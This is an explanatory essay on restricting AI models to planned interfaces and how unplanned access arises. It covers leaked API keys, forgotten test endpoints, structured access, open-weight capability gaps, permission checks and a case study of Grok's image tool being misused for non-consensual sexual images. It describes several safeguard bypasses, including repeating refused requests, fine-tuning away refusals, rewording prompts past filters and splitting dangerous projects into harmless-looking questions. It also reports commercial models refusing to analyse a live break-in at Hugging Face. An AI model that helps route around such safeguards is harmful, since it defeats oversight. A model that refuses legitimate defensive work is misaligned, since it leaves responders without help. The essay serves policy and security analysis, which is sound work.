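# Limiting AI systems to planned interfaces, and how unplanned access arises

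## What a planned interface is, and what else can reach a model

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. The companies that make the most capable models mostly keep them on their own servers, so users don't get a copy. Instead, users type into a chat page or phone app, or write a program that sends text over the internet and receives text back. Each of these is an interface, which is any route by which a person or program can send input to the model and get output back. An interface for programs is called an application programming interface (API).

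Usually two companies are involved in giving people access to a model. The provider supplies the model, and the deployer builds it into a product, such as a bank's help page or a homework app. Both want to prevent misuse. Training can incline a model to refuse certain requests, and the model keeps that inclination wherever it runs. Safeguards are separate from the model and include filters on inputs and outputs, limits on how much one account can use, monitoring, and checks on who holds an account.

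A planned interface is one that the provider or deployer designed for use and protected with its safeguards. An unplanned access point is a working route to the model that nobody designed for that purpose. A forgotten test page is a typical example.

The researcher Toby Shevlane used the term structured access for keeping a model back and letting people use it through a controlled service. Some developers instead release open-weight models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone can download. Whoever downloads such a model can run it without the developer's safeguards. They then have their own interfaces to plan, and may overlook some.

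### The path of one request

In an invented example, a customer asks the support chatbot of an online garden tool shop where her parcel is.

Her message starts in the client, the software on the user's side that sends requests. Her client is the chat window in her browser. The window may cap the length of a message or offer a menu in place of free typing. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for deployers, lists both as ways to reduce misuse. But the browser runs on the user's own machine, so anyone who can write a ten-line script can send the same message without the window and avoid a cap that exists only there.

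The message goes next to the shop's server, where most of the deployer's safeguards belong. The shop can require a log-in, run the text through a moderation filter, or hold an answer until a human has checked it. It also adds a system prompt, which *AI governance challenges part 2*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes as instructions that the user doesn't see and that the application attaches to every request. System prompts can differ even between a single provider's own interfaces. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, puts one at the start of every conversation in its web, desktop and mobile apps, but according to its *System prompts* page, updates to that prompt do not apply to the API.

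The server then attaches a credential, such as a key, token or password, that identifies who is asking and what they may do. The shop's credential is an API key. Anyone who copies that key can send requests straight to the provider, skipping every earlier step, including the shop's log-in, its moderation filter and its system prompt about garden tools. The provider's records will still show the shop as the customer. For this reason, OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* tells deployers never to put a key in browser or app code and to route all requests through their own server. An IP allowlist reduces this risk by limiting the network addresses from which an account's requests may come. OpenAI rejects requests from any other address, even when the key is valid. Anthropic introduced a test version of the same control on November 5, 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*.

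The request then arrives at an endpoint, the network address at which an API accepts requests. A provider may have several. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2, which it released in November 2026, on six platforms for programmers, five of which run through the clouds of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All six were planned, but they don't behave identically. An older tool for operating a computer still works on Amazon's Bedrock but returns an error on the others.

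Other software can also sit on the path to a model. Many organisations run a gateway, which passes their own requests to one or more providers and can keep keys and limits in one place. A gateway protects only the traffic that goes through it, and *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, points out that programs inside an organisation often call internal APIs directly. A relay is a third-party service that sells access to a provider's models using credentials it holds, so it looks like the customer to the provider.

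The provider's own safeguards come next, and a release from June 2026 shows how much can depend on them. Anthropic launched the same trained model under two names, with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, protected by classifiers, separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from answering. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, an older and weaker model answers instead. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. In Anthropic's tests of offensive cyber tasks, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, while the company described Mythos 5 as the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity. Nobody in those tests tried to get around the classifiers, so the results show how the safeguards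 handle plain requests, but not how well they would stop a determined attacker.

The request now reaches the model, which produces the answer about the parcel. Someone who can connect directly to the machine running the model, or who has a copy of the weights, can bypass all the earlier steps and faces only the limits trained into the model.

The last part is the log. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, including traffic through other companies' platforms, partly to catch attacks that run across many requests. Each request in such an attack may look innocent, so detecting the attack requires reading them together. The log also has to distinguish individual users, but by default it may identify only the shop. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that deployers attach a safety identifier, a code for each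 end user. Since October 20, 2026, deployers and resellers have been able to send Anthropic similar information, so that it can ban one end customer instead of the whole organisation. These identifiers are unreliable if the shop's key is stolen, because the thief has no reason to label requests honestly.

Because any single safeguard can fail, security engineers usually use defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as multiple layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, the others still hold. Making the layers independent is the hard part. The shop may count a log-in, a filter, a message cap and a system prompt as four layers, but one copied key gets past all four because they are all on the same route to the model.

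### Planned routes and permitted uses

Whether somebody planned a route is separate from whether the rules permit a particular use of it. Planned and unplanned routes are each used in both permitted and forbidden ways, though people often assume that any use of a planned route is permitted and any use of an unplanned one is forbidden.

| | Permitted use | Forbidden use |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned route** | A customer asks the shop's chat window about her parcel. | A programmer lends a friend the key to a paid API account. |
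| **Unplanned route** | An employee who may use the model at work asks it a question through a test page that everyone else has forgotten. | A stranger copies a key out of a website's code and runs programs at the owner's expense. |

The lent key is unsanctioned use, which means use that the provider's terms forbid, even when it runs through a planned interface. OpenAI's terms forbid sharing keys. The provider cannot prevent this by closing the route, because the route is the product it sells. It has to tell the key's holders apart, or notice that an account's activity has started to look like that of two people. Jailbreaking usually belongs in the same cell of the table. CFG describe it as wording a prompt so that the model breaches the developer's safeguards while those safeguards remain in place. A jailbreaker has to get past the filter, which someone on an unplanned route may never encounter.

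The employee using the test page has done nothing wrong, so a shop that looks only for bad behaviour will miss this route to the model. Because the traffic is ordinary and nobody complains, the page stays up until someone with worse intentions finds it.

The provider and the deployer may disagree about whether a route is planned. When the stranger uses the copied key at the provider's endpoint, the key is genuine and the provider did plan the endpoint. But a route is the whole path, and nobody at the shop or the provider designed one that runs from a stranger's laptop, through a key in a web page, to a model whose use is billed to the shop.

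### The shop on launch day

In the invented example of the garden tool shop, customers can reach the model in six ways once the chatbot goes live, but the manager believes the chat window is the only one.

The shop's chat window sends visitors' messages to an endpoint on the shop's server. Any visitor can find the endpoint's address with the tools built into a browser. A script that calls the endpoint directly is still subject to the system prompt and the log-in check, because both are on the server. It avoids the cap of twenty messages a day, which is in the page. The shop can't close the endpoint without closing the chatbot, but it can move the cap to the server.

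The developers also have a test copy at a different address. They turned off its moderation filter in August because it kept interrupting their work, and they never put the page behind a log-in, since only they knew the address. An old version from a spring pilot, with a looser system prompt, is also still running because without it the shop's phone app would stop working for customers who haven't updated it.

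A developer pasted the API key into the page's code for a demonstration and forgot to remove it. Anyone who uses the key directly bypasses everything the shop built, leaving only the provider's safeguards. The shop can revoke the key in a minute if somebody notices the problem, and an expiry date would eventually disable the key even if nobody did. The shop has set up an email alert for high spending, but OpenAI warns that alerts alone don't stop traffic and that a deployer who wants a cut-off has to switch on a hard limit.

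Finally, a delivery company has built the chatbot into its own parcel-tracking page, using a credential the shop issued. The shop signed a contract allowing this, but it does not know whether the delivery company checks who its users are or has passed the credential to a contractor.

Careful questioning of the shop's staff would find only three of these six routes, and the three it missed would have the fewest safeguards. The manager would name the chat window and might remember the delivery company because of the contract. A developer would add the endpoint. Only the people who set up the test copy and the pilot would know about them, and those people may have moved to another team. Nobody would name the key, because someone left it there by accident.

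### Why software teams lose track of endpoints

The shop's mistake is a common one in software security and predates chatbots. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, ranked it ninth among the ten API risks on its 2023 list, under the name *Improper Inventory Management*. OWASP says a team should be able to state, for each API host (a machine or address that serves an API), which environment it runs in, such as production or testing, who should have network access to it, and which version it is. A team without explicit answers has what OWASP calls a documentation blindspot. So does a team with an outdated inventory or no plan for retiring old versions.

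The entry's main illustration, a made-up social network, closely resembles the shop's test copy. The network sends a six-digit code to anyone who wants to reset a password, and a separate component in front of the official API limits how fast a person can guess codes. A researcher finds a beta host running the same API and password system without that component, and can reset any user's password by trying codes until one works. There are a million possible codes, and a script making a hundred guesses a second can try them all in under three hours. At five guesses an hour, the same search would take more than twenty years.

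*Improper Inventory Management* gives a second example that is relevant to the delivery company. An outside firm's app gets consent from 270,000 users of a social network, but the firm obtains private information about 50 million because the network doesn't restrict the flow of data tightly enough. The network had planned the integration but not how much data the firm could reach through it.

Chandramouli and Butcher say that most organisations have gaps in their API inventories, even those that manage their other inventories well. They give no figure, so this is better read as experienced judgement than as a measurement, but their reasons are persuasive. Many teams build APIs in different places, and a company inherits more when it buys another company. Staff set up "shadow" APIs, such as the shop's test copy, for debugging or testing, and these often skip the standard security review. "Zombie"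 APIs, such as the shop's spring pilot, keep running after something newer has replaced them, because some callers haven't moved over or because no team is responsible for them any longer. Barracuda's *OWASP Top 10 API security risks* (2023) explains that old versions attract attackers because the ways to exploit them are often already public and nobody has applied the fix.

Modern tools make this worse by making it easy to put a new service online. The Japanese edition of OWASP's entry, *API9:2023 不適切なインベントリ管理 (Improper Inventory Management)*, links unnecessarily exposed hosts to cloud computing and the practice of splitting applications into small independent services. It adds that attackers can easily find these hosts through well-chosen web searches, listings of the names under a company's domain, or search engines for internet-connected machines. An outsider who looks for machines that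 respond may therefore know more about what is exposed than the owner, who works from a list of what people remember building.

OWASP's remedy is to inventory every host and protect every exposed version, not only the current one. Chandramouli and Butcher go further, arguing that there is no meaningful difference between internal and external callers, so every API should check every request. For AI models, that suggests a rival approach, which is to assume that stray routes will exist and put the safeguards so close to the model that no route avoids them. This would have stopped the guessing on the beta host. It works less well for the garden shop, because the provider can block dangerous requests next to the model but can't know that the shop's chatbot should discuss only its products and deliveries unless the shop supplies that rule.

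The stricter approach is to make a model reachable only by routes that someone has planned and approved. This requires somebody to know every route, and it would shut out blameless employees who use other routes, as well as thieves.

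## The proposal to release AI only through controlled interfaces

In the early 2020s, people who worried about the misuse of AI argued mostly about which models and code developers should publish and which they should keep secret. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) pointed to an option that this debate tended to miss. A developer can let people use a trained model without giving them the model file, which they could copy. He compares this to a keycard that opens some of the rooms in a building.

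Developers use structured access to prevent harmful use, including harm the user doesn't intend, and to stop users from escaping the limits by modifying the system or building their own version. Neither is much use without the other. For example, if a developer trains a model to avoid dangerous topics and then publishes the weights, anyone with the skill can retrain it to cover them.

A developer can limit use through the software or through the procedure for getting access. Suppose a developer doesn't want people to use a language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or could ask applicants what they want the model for and reject those who say diagnosis. Applicants can lie, so someone also has to monitor how they use the model after they get access.

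Publishing a model with a piece missing works badly. Microsoft researchers who built a chatbot called DialoGPT worried about its offensive outputs, so they released it without the last bit of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. More generally, Shevlane thinks no amount of information about a model lets a person do only good things with it. The developer also can't take information back or stop recipients from passing it on.

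### Why cloud services suit the idea better

A developer could try to build the limits into software that runs on the user's own machine. Shevlane reviews several techniques, such as encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, or adding extra weights that ruin its performance if anyone alters them. He still calls this an uphill struggle, since the user has the file and the developer can't see what the user does with it. Some products, such as self-driving cars, have to run locally because they must keep working when they lose their internet connection.

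With a cloud service, the developer can require a log-in, watch for rule-breaking, ban an account, and withdraw a feature that turns out to be dangerous. A cap on queries also makes it harder to train a copy of the model on its answers.

An early example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered from 2020 through a web page and an API. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It also wanted outside developers to keep their applications narrow, so a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable. To build one, a developer could put each user's question below a few sample exchanges, including one in which the bot declined a question about a presidential election, and hope that GPT-3 would follow the pattern. Because every prompt went through the API, OpenAI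 could notice if the developer later dropped the restriction.

OpenAI did not want developers using GPT-3 through its API to build open-ended chatbots, but in November 2022 it launched one itself, ChatGPT. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the change, but it shows how much discretion structured access gives to whoever runs the interface. Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind an API partly for commercial reasons.

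### Six levels of release

Structured access falls in the middle of a range of release options. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides this range into six levels, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access, and perhaps no news that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
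| Staged | More of the system over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | A page or app for simple inputs and outputs | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for programs, sometimes with tools to adapt the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, including training data and code | BLOOM, by the BigScience research community |

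Systems can move along this range without their developers' consent. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image model Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before releasing the weights, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. Approved users can also share their screens or log-ins, or send the files to a colleague. Solaiman still considers restricted access worthwhile because it creates some barrier.

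Ranking access on a single scale from closed to open can mislead, though. An auditor who may inspect a model's internals but not keep a copy has more access than a chatbot user in one respect and perhaps less in others. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, separate which parts of a model a developer shares from what people may do with them and who those people are. People may be allowed to sample outputs, inspect the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on extra examples. The paper calls for "model access governance" to become a research field because decisions about access rest mostly on theoretical risks and benefits, with little data on what each kind of access enables. Developers may let dangerous models spread irreversibly if they allow too much access, or block useful applications and safety research if they allow too little.

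Releasing a model also doesn't determine who can use it in practice. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish availability from accessibility, which depends on money and hardware, how easy the model is to operate, and whether it does what a given user needs, for instance in that user's language. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running it required at least $200,000 of specialised chips, even at reduced numerical precision, plus the servers to hold them. Most people would instead pay another company hosting the model about $5 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

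A way of accessing a model may exist but be useless to nearly everyone until someone builds a cheap, simple interface for it. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of apps built on image models, which people, including minors, have used to make sexual images of others without their consent. Such an app doesn't change the model's release status, but it sharply increases the number of people who can misuse the model.

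### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for allowing only planned interfaces is short:

1. The developer's safeguards sit at the interface.
2. A route that skips the interface skips the safeguards.
3. So the only routes to a model should be ones that the safeguards cover.

Many safeguards sit at the interface. Monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute. But trained refusals are part of the model itself, so they apply even to a stranger using the garden shop's forgotten test page.

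How much protection this gives depends on what the access route provides. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI, that anyone with the weights can easily remove current safeguards by fine-tuning. They cite evidence that current safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which may be why fine-tuning removes it so easily. Deleting the dangerous knowledge would be better, but researchers dispute whether any existing method actually does that.

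If a route only lets people send questions, the model's trained refusals stay in place. But the route may be unmonitored, and repeating a request can be enough to get past a refusal. When AISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but it complied after the testers repeated the request a few times. On a monitored interface, an account that kept repeating refused requests would be easy to spot.

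The second premise holds only for safeguards on the access route being used. Whoever used the copied key in the garden shop example bypassed the shop's filter but not the provider's. A planned interface can also introduce vulnerabilities. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an API, and Shah and colleagues warn that even harmless-looking training data can remove the model's refusals. They also cite research in which attackers used ordinary API queries to recover approximate weights or details of a model's design. Kembery and colleagues therefore want developers to test a model separately under each kind of access. A model that resists jailbreaks in a chat window may not resist them once users can fine-tune it or read its internal reasoning.

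The premises don't fully support the conclusion, because safeguards placed next to the model would cover unplanned access routes without closing them. Closing the routes is better when a safeguard depends on knowing who is asking. A hospital's security team and a criminal attacking the hospital may send the same request, and a classifier that receives only the text can't distinguish between them.

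Planned interfaces don't prevent misuse by themselves. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Together, the models flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren concludes that legitimate security work and criminal hacking look alike without knowledge of the user's intent, not that safeguards are useless. A planned interface helps with this only if it includes some check on the user, and many require little more than an email address and a payment card.

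### Who gets to decide

Whoever runs the only interface to a model decides who may use it and for what. Solaiman treats this concentration of power as one of the most prominent reasons to open models up. A few large companies have the data, computing power and sales channels to build and deploy the strongest systems. Most of these companies are in Western countries, and their values shape products that people use everywhere. A provider that controls every way to access a model can also shut out competing software.

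Shevlane replies that structured access doesn't require the company to make the decisions. Governments or independent civil society bodies could set the rules, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. He also disputes that publishing a model distributes power. Using a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, he argues that people who download a model gain the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how others use it. And many AI tools mostly help those who are already powerful. For example, employees can't use their company's worker surveillance system to monitor their boss.

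Hohfeld's distinction is a good answer to the claim that open release makes AI democratic, but it is less convincing to a small firm that has to ask a foreign company for permission when it could be running its own copy. The firm would benefit from being free to use the system even if it had no say over how others use it.

Moving the decision to public bodies would address the complaint more directly, though this remains largely an aspiration. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (October 2026) proposes that regulators run tiers of access according to whether a person wants to learn, explore or do frontier work. This would move discretion from companies to governments, which can also misuse it. One of Shevlane's examples of a good use of structured access is refusing a government that wants AI for political repression, which a company could hardly do if that government ran the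 tiers.

### What outside researchers can see

A researcher with only a chat window can see what a model answers but can learn very little about why. AISI says that certain safety research, including some of its own team's work on model transparency, requires access to the model's weights. Kembery and colleagues argue that if access rules keep such researchers out while models are still fairly harmless, the world may lose its best period for safety research.

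Shevlane's answer is to build better interfaces. A researcher could write a tool that analyses a model's internals and send it to the developer, who would run it and return the results. Trusted researchers could get deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. This works for a planned experiment but is slow for exploratory work, where each question depends on the last result. It also lets the developer see, and perhaps refuse, an investigation that might embarrass it. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a developer who chooses trusted researchers from priority fields may also miss useful contributions from people nobody thought to invite.

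Even when companies let outsiders test for dangerous capabilities, the public often can't tell how much access the testers had. To make reporting more consistent, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a common scale that covers access to the model, information about it, and time for testing. The scale includes levels that correspond to the requirements of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It would at least stop a company from describing a week of access to the public API in the same terms as a month of access to the model's internals.

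### Open-weight models as an objection

If people can download a model that is nearly as good, restricting the best one may accomplish little. Uren argues that routine hacking no longer requires a frontier model and that the guardrails on free models are easy to remove. He thinks efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors cannot succeed, and he tells governments to prepare for a world where everyone has the equivalent of Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos on a desktop computer.

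The objection depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. AISI measured this for cybersecurity by matching each leading open-weight model to a closed model with about the same score and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. In one of AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. The overall gap was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's tests of models released between January and September 2025.

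Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research group's findings, put the cyber gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 on October 16, 2026. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months across capabilities in general.

There are several reasons not to rely heavily on these figures. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single number doesn't show which capabilities the test covers. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap when hosting companies run the open models poorly. The gap can also widen suddenly. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in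 April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and its four-to-seven-month figure doesn't predict how soon open models will match them. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found the new Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models.

A gap between release dates also differs from the delay a restriction causes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes this gap from the time an attacker needs to switch to a substitute and from the time before anyone carries out an attack or puts a defence in place. An attacker with a working setup around an open model may switch in an afternoon, while a hospital may need a year to replace its old software.

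On this evidence, the objection refutes the claim that controlled interfaces can keep a capability out of circulation permanently, but not the more modest claim that they delay its spread. AISI treats the gap as a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become freely available. It is doubtful that half a year is enough. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which its developers had published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defenders who take months to install an update gain little from a six-month head start.

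Restrictions on AI models can also hinder people responding to an attack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that during a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse traces of the live attack. The company instead used GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. That may be right about open models in general, but it doesn't address Hugging Face's problem, which was that a legitimate user had no quick way to prove its legitimacy in an emergency.

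### Checking permission when a request is dangerous

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan (Shah et al.) describes an approach that might have helped, in which the full model is broadly available and users' permission is checked only when they try to use a dual-use capability, meaning one that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Most users of a capable model never ask it for anything dangerous, so vetting all of them takes a lot of work for little benefit.

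Suppose the capability is finding flaws in software. A detector checks whether each user request calls for that capability, and the model answers as usual if it doesn't. Otherwise, the model helps only if another layer confirms that the user has passed a review. The review could include a statement of intended use, a government-issued identity document and a check against lists of known terrorists. After approval, the provider would monitor the account for signs that it had changed hands or that its use no longer matched the stated purpose.

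A strict filter that simply refuses requests annoys legitimate experts, which gives the provider a reason to loosen it. Permission checks avoid this problem because the experts have already passed review, so the provider can set the detector to react to anything remotely suspicious without blocking them. Hugging Face's security staff could have registered before the break-in and kept working during it.

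A user could still evade the detector by dividing a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. Shah and colleagues describe how bank customers similarly split large payments to avoid the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, until lawmakers made the splitting itself a crime. Permission also belongs to an account, so someone who steals an approved user's credential gets that user's permission.

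The same plan includes an alternative with two versions of the model. Everyone gets a version without the dangerous capability, and approved users reach the complete one through a separate, secured endpoint. Anthropic's vetted access to Claude Mythos is similar, except that the trained model is the same and only the safeguards differ. The separate endpoint doesn't rely on a detector to recognise each dangerous request, but it creates a second route directly to the most dangerous version, and somebody has to make sure that only approved users can use it.

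### Restricting access after release

Developers won't foresee every danger before release, so they also need ways to tighten access afterwards. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents and lists five kinds of restriction: blocking particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down.

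In one of their invented cases, a company raises the number of prompts users may send per hour. The change makes it practical to run the model as an agent that works through long tasks by itself, and many startups build products on it. Journalists then discover that a political group has used such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for several months while it identifies the culprits, exempting only customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services.

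In a second invented case, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat another company's filters. That company considers keeping its service open for approved customers, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue, so it withdraws its model completely until it has trained better defences.

A company can act this quickly only if it has prepared. O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Much of it happens before anything goes wrong, when the company decides what would trigger a restriction, who can order it, and what customers will use instead. They also recommend writing the possibility of sudden limits into contracts, so that customers can't treat one as a breach.

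A model becomes harder to withdraw the longer it has been in use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. Shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies rely on could itself cause deaths, and customers might move to a less scrupulous competitor. O'Brien and colleagues think regulation or industry standards may have to offset this disincentive, since the careful company otherwise bears the losses alone.

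These restrictions are largely unenforceable for open-weight models. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual malicious users. But existing copies keep working, and their owners may never install a fix. The developer of a closed model has far more control, as long as it applies the restriction to every interface that offers the feature. If a company removes a feature from its website but not from its phone app, users can switch to the app.

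## Grok's image tool: one interface restricted while others stayed open

In January 2026, the social network X restricted the AI image tool in Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, on one interface, but people could still use it through several others. Grok has its own app and a website, Grok.com. X, which Musk also owns, had built a version of the model into its social network as well. According to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, this integration brought the model to a much wider audience. The companies had designed all of these interfaces for the public, so people could use them without a stolen key or a forgotten test page.

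### The first limit

iKNOW Politics' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* dates the launch of Grok's picture editing to late December 2025. A user could ask the Grok account on X to change somebody's photo and get the result as a public reply. X also put an edit tool on every photo. According to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk’s Grok App Restricts AI Image Editing Tool After Backlash*, users began almost immediately to undress women in pictures, or to show them in sexual poses or as victims of violence.

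The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh followed the Grok account for 24 hours and counted roughly 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, 85% of its output. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the five other leading sites for such images averaged 79 new ones an hour. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites a figure from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour, which roughly agrees with Oh's count. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) also puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

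On January 9, Grok announced on X that only paying subscribers could now generate and edit images. The argument for the restriction was that X has subscribers' card details and could identify anyone who misused the tool. Henry Ajder, a British deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that identifying an offender afterwards doesn't limit what the model will make. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whom users had targeted, said that many of the accounts misusing the tool already belonged to verified subscribers. A spokesperson for the British prime minister complained that X had turned making unlawful images into a premium service.

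Grok's post announcing the limit also made it sound broader than it was. Nolan reported that day that the vast majority of users could no longer use the feature, a natural reading of the post. TechSpot later explained that X had stopped only free users who made requests in public replies to Grok. Anyone could still edit an image on X's desktop site, or by holding a finger on it in X's phone app. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone Grok app also still made pictures for people without a subscription.

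One reason to restrict the public replies first was that each one published the image it made, often where the woman in the photo would see it. But Oh's count covered only what the Grok account posted. The standalone app doesn't share its images publicly, so if users moved there, outside researchers would have seen the count fall without knowing how many images people were still making.

### The second round of limits

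X's safety team announced further measures on January 14. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers, and its other image features would remain available only to paying subscribers. X would also block users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing in places where that is illegal. This regional block covered the Grok account and "Grok in X", the chatbot inside the social network.

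| Interface | After January 9 | After January 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Public replies from the Grok account on X | Paying subscribers only | Paying subscribers only, with a ban on editing real people into revealing clothing |
| Edit button on X's website | Open to free users | Still open to free users on January 15 |
| Image editing in X's phone app | Open to free users | Still able to undress real women, using a free account |
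| Standalone Grok app and Grok.com | App open without a subscription | Absent from X's announcement; Grok.com still able to produce nudity |

The last column comes from tests that reporters and researchers ran within about a day of the announcement. Matthews (2026), in The Washington Times, found that free users could click on an image, select the edit button and type a prompt. The Verge's staff in Britain, where X said its regional block applied, could still edit pictures of real women to undress them and put them in sexual poses. TechSpot notes that they often only had to rephrase the request.

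Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, told Wired that Grok.com could still generate photorealistic nudity "in ways that Grok on X cannot". Bouchaud could also upload a photo of a person there and get back an image of them in a bikini. This is the best evidence that X applied its new rule only to its own product, not to a capability that both services shared. It isn't conclusive, because an outsider can't tell whether the two services ran exactly the same model. The Verge's result shows a different weakness, which is that users could get around the filter by rewording a request. That filter would have failed on Grok.com too, even if xAI had installed it there on the first day.

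Anyone with a free account could find these gaps in a few minutes, and xAI and X could have closed them, since between them they ran every interface. Musk said responsibility lay with users, who would face the same consequences for making illegal content with Grok as for uploading it. He also said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. That denial is narrower than Vergnolle's count, which covers sexual abuse material and not just nudity. xAI sent an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies," when journalists asked for comment.

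Vergnolle argues that the gaps were deliberate, and that the company removed its guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Understaffing could also explain why a hurried fix missed half the interfaces. But if Vergnolle is right, the case shows that the proposal to allow only planned interfaces depends on the planners wanting the safeguards to work.

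### Where to put the limit

A company that offers one image model through several products can put a rule in each product, in a shared service that all the products call, or in the model itself.

Adding a rule to a single product is the quickest option. The team that runs the product can write it in an afternoon, and the product already has data on whether the user pays, which country they are in and whether the result will be public. The simplest version is a line in the system prompt, like the one telling the garden shop's chatbot to discuss only tools and deliveries, but a persistent customer may get the model to ignore it. The larger drawback is that each rule must be built and tested separately for every interface. Three rules across four interfaces make twelve combinations, and somebody has to test them again whenever a rule changes. If a team forgets one, it gets no error message.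 A new interface also has no rules until somebody adds them.

With a shared service, every product sends its image requests through one system that checks the prompt and the finished picture before returning anything. The company writes the rule once, but it has to check every image, including the millions of harmless ones. A mistake also affects every product at once, whether the filter wrongly blocks swimwear catalogues or misses a prompt worded to get past it. The service depends on the products to supply information it lacks, such as the user's country. Like a gateway, it doesn't check images from a product that a team connects directly to the model.

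Changing the model means removing sexual images from its training data or training it to refuse requests for them. This is the only one of the three options that works when users reach the model through an unplanned route. It is also the slowest and may damage lawful uses such as medical illustration, and users can get around a trained refusal by rewording their requests or fine-tuning the model. The model also can't determine from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to the edit, or whether the user is in a country where the result is illegal.

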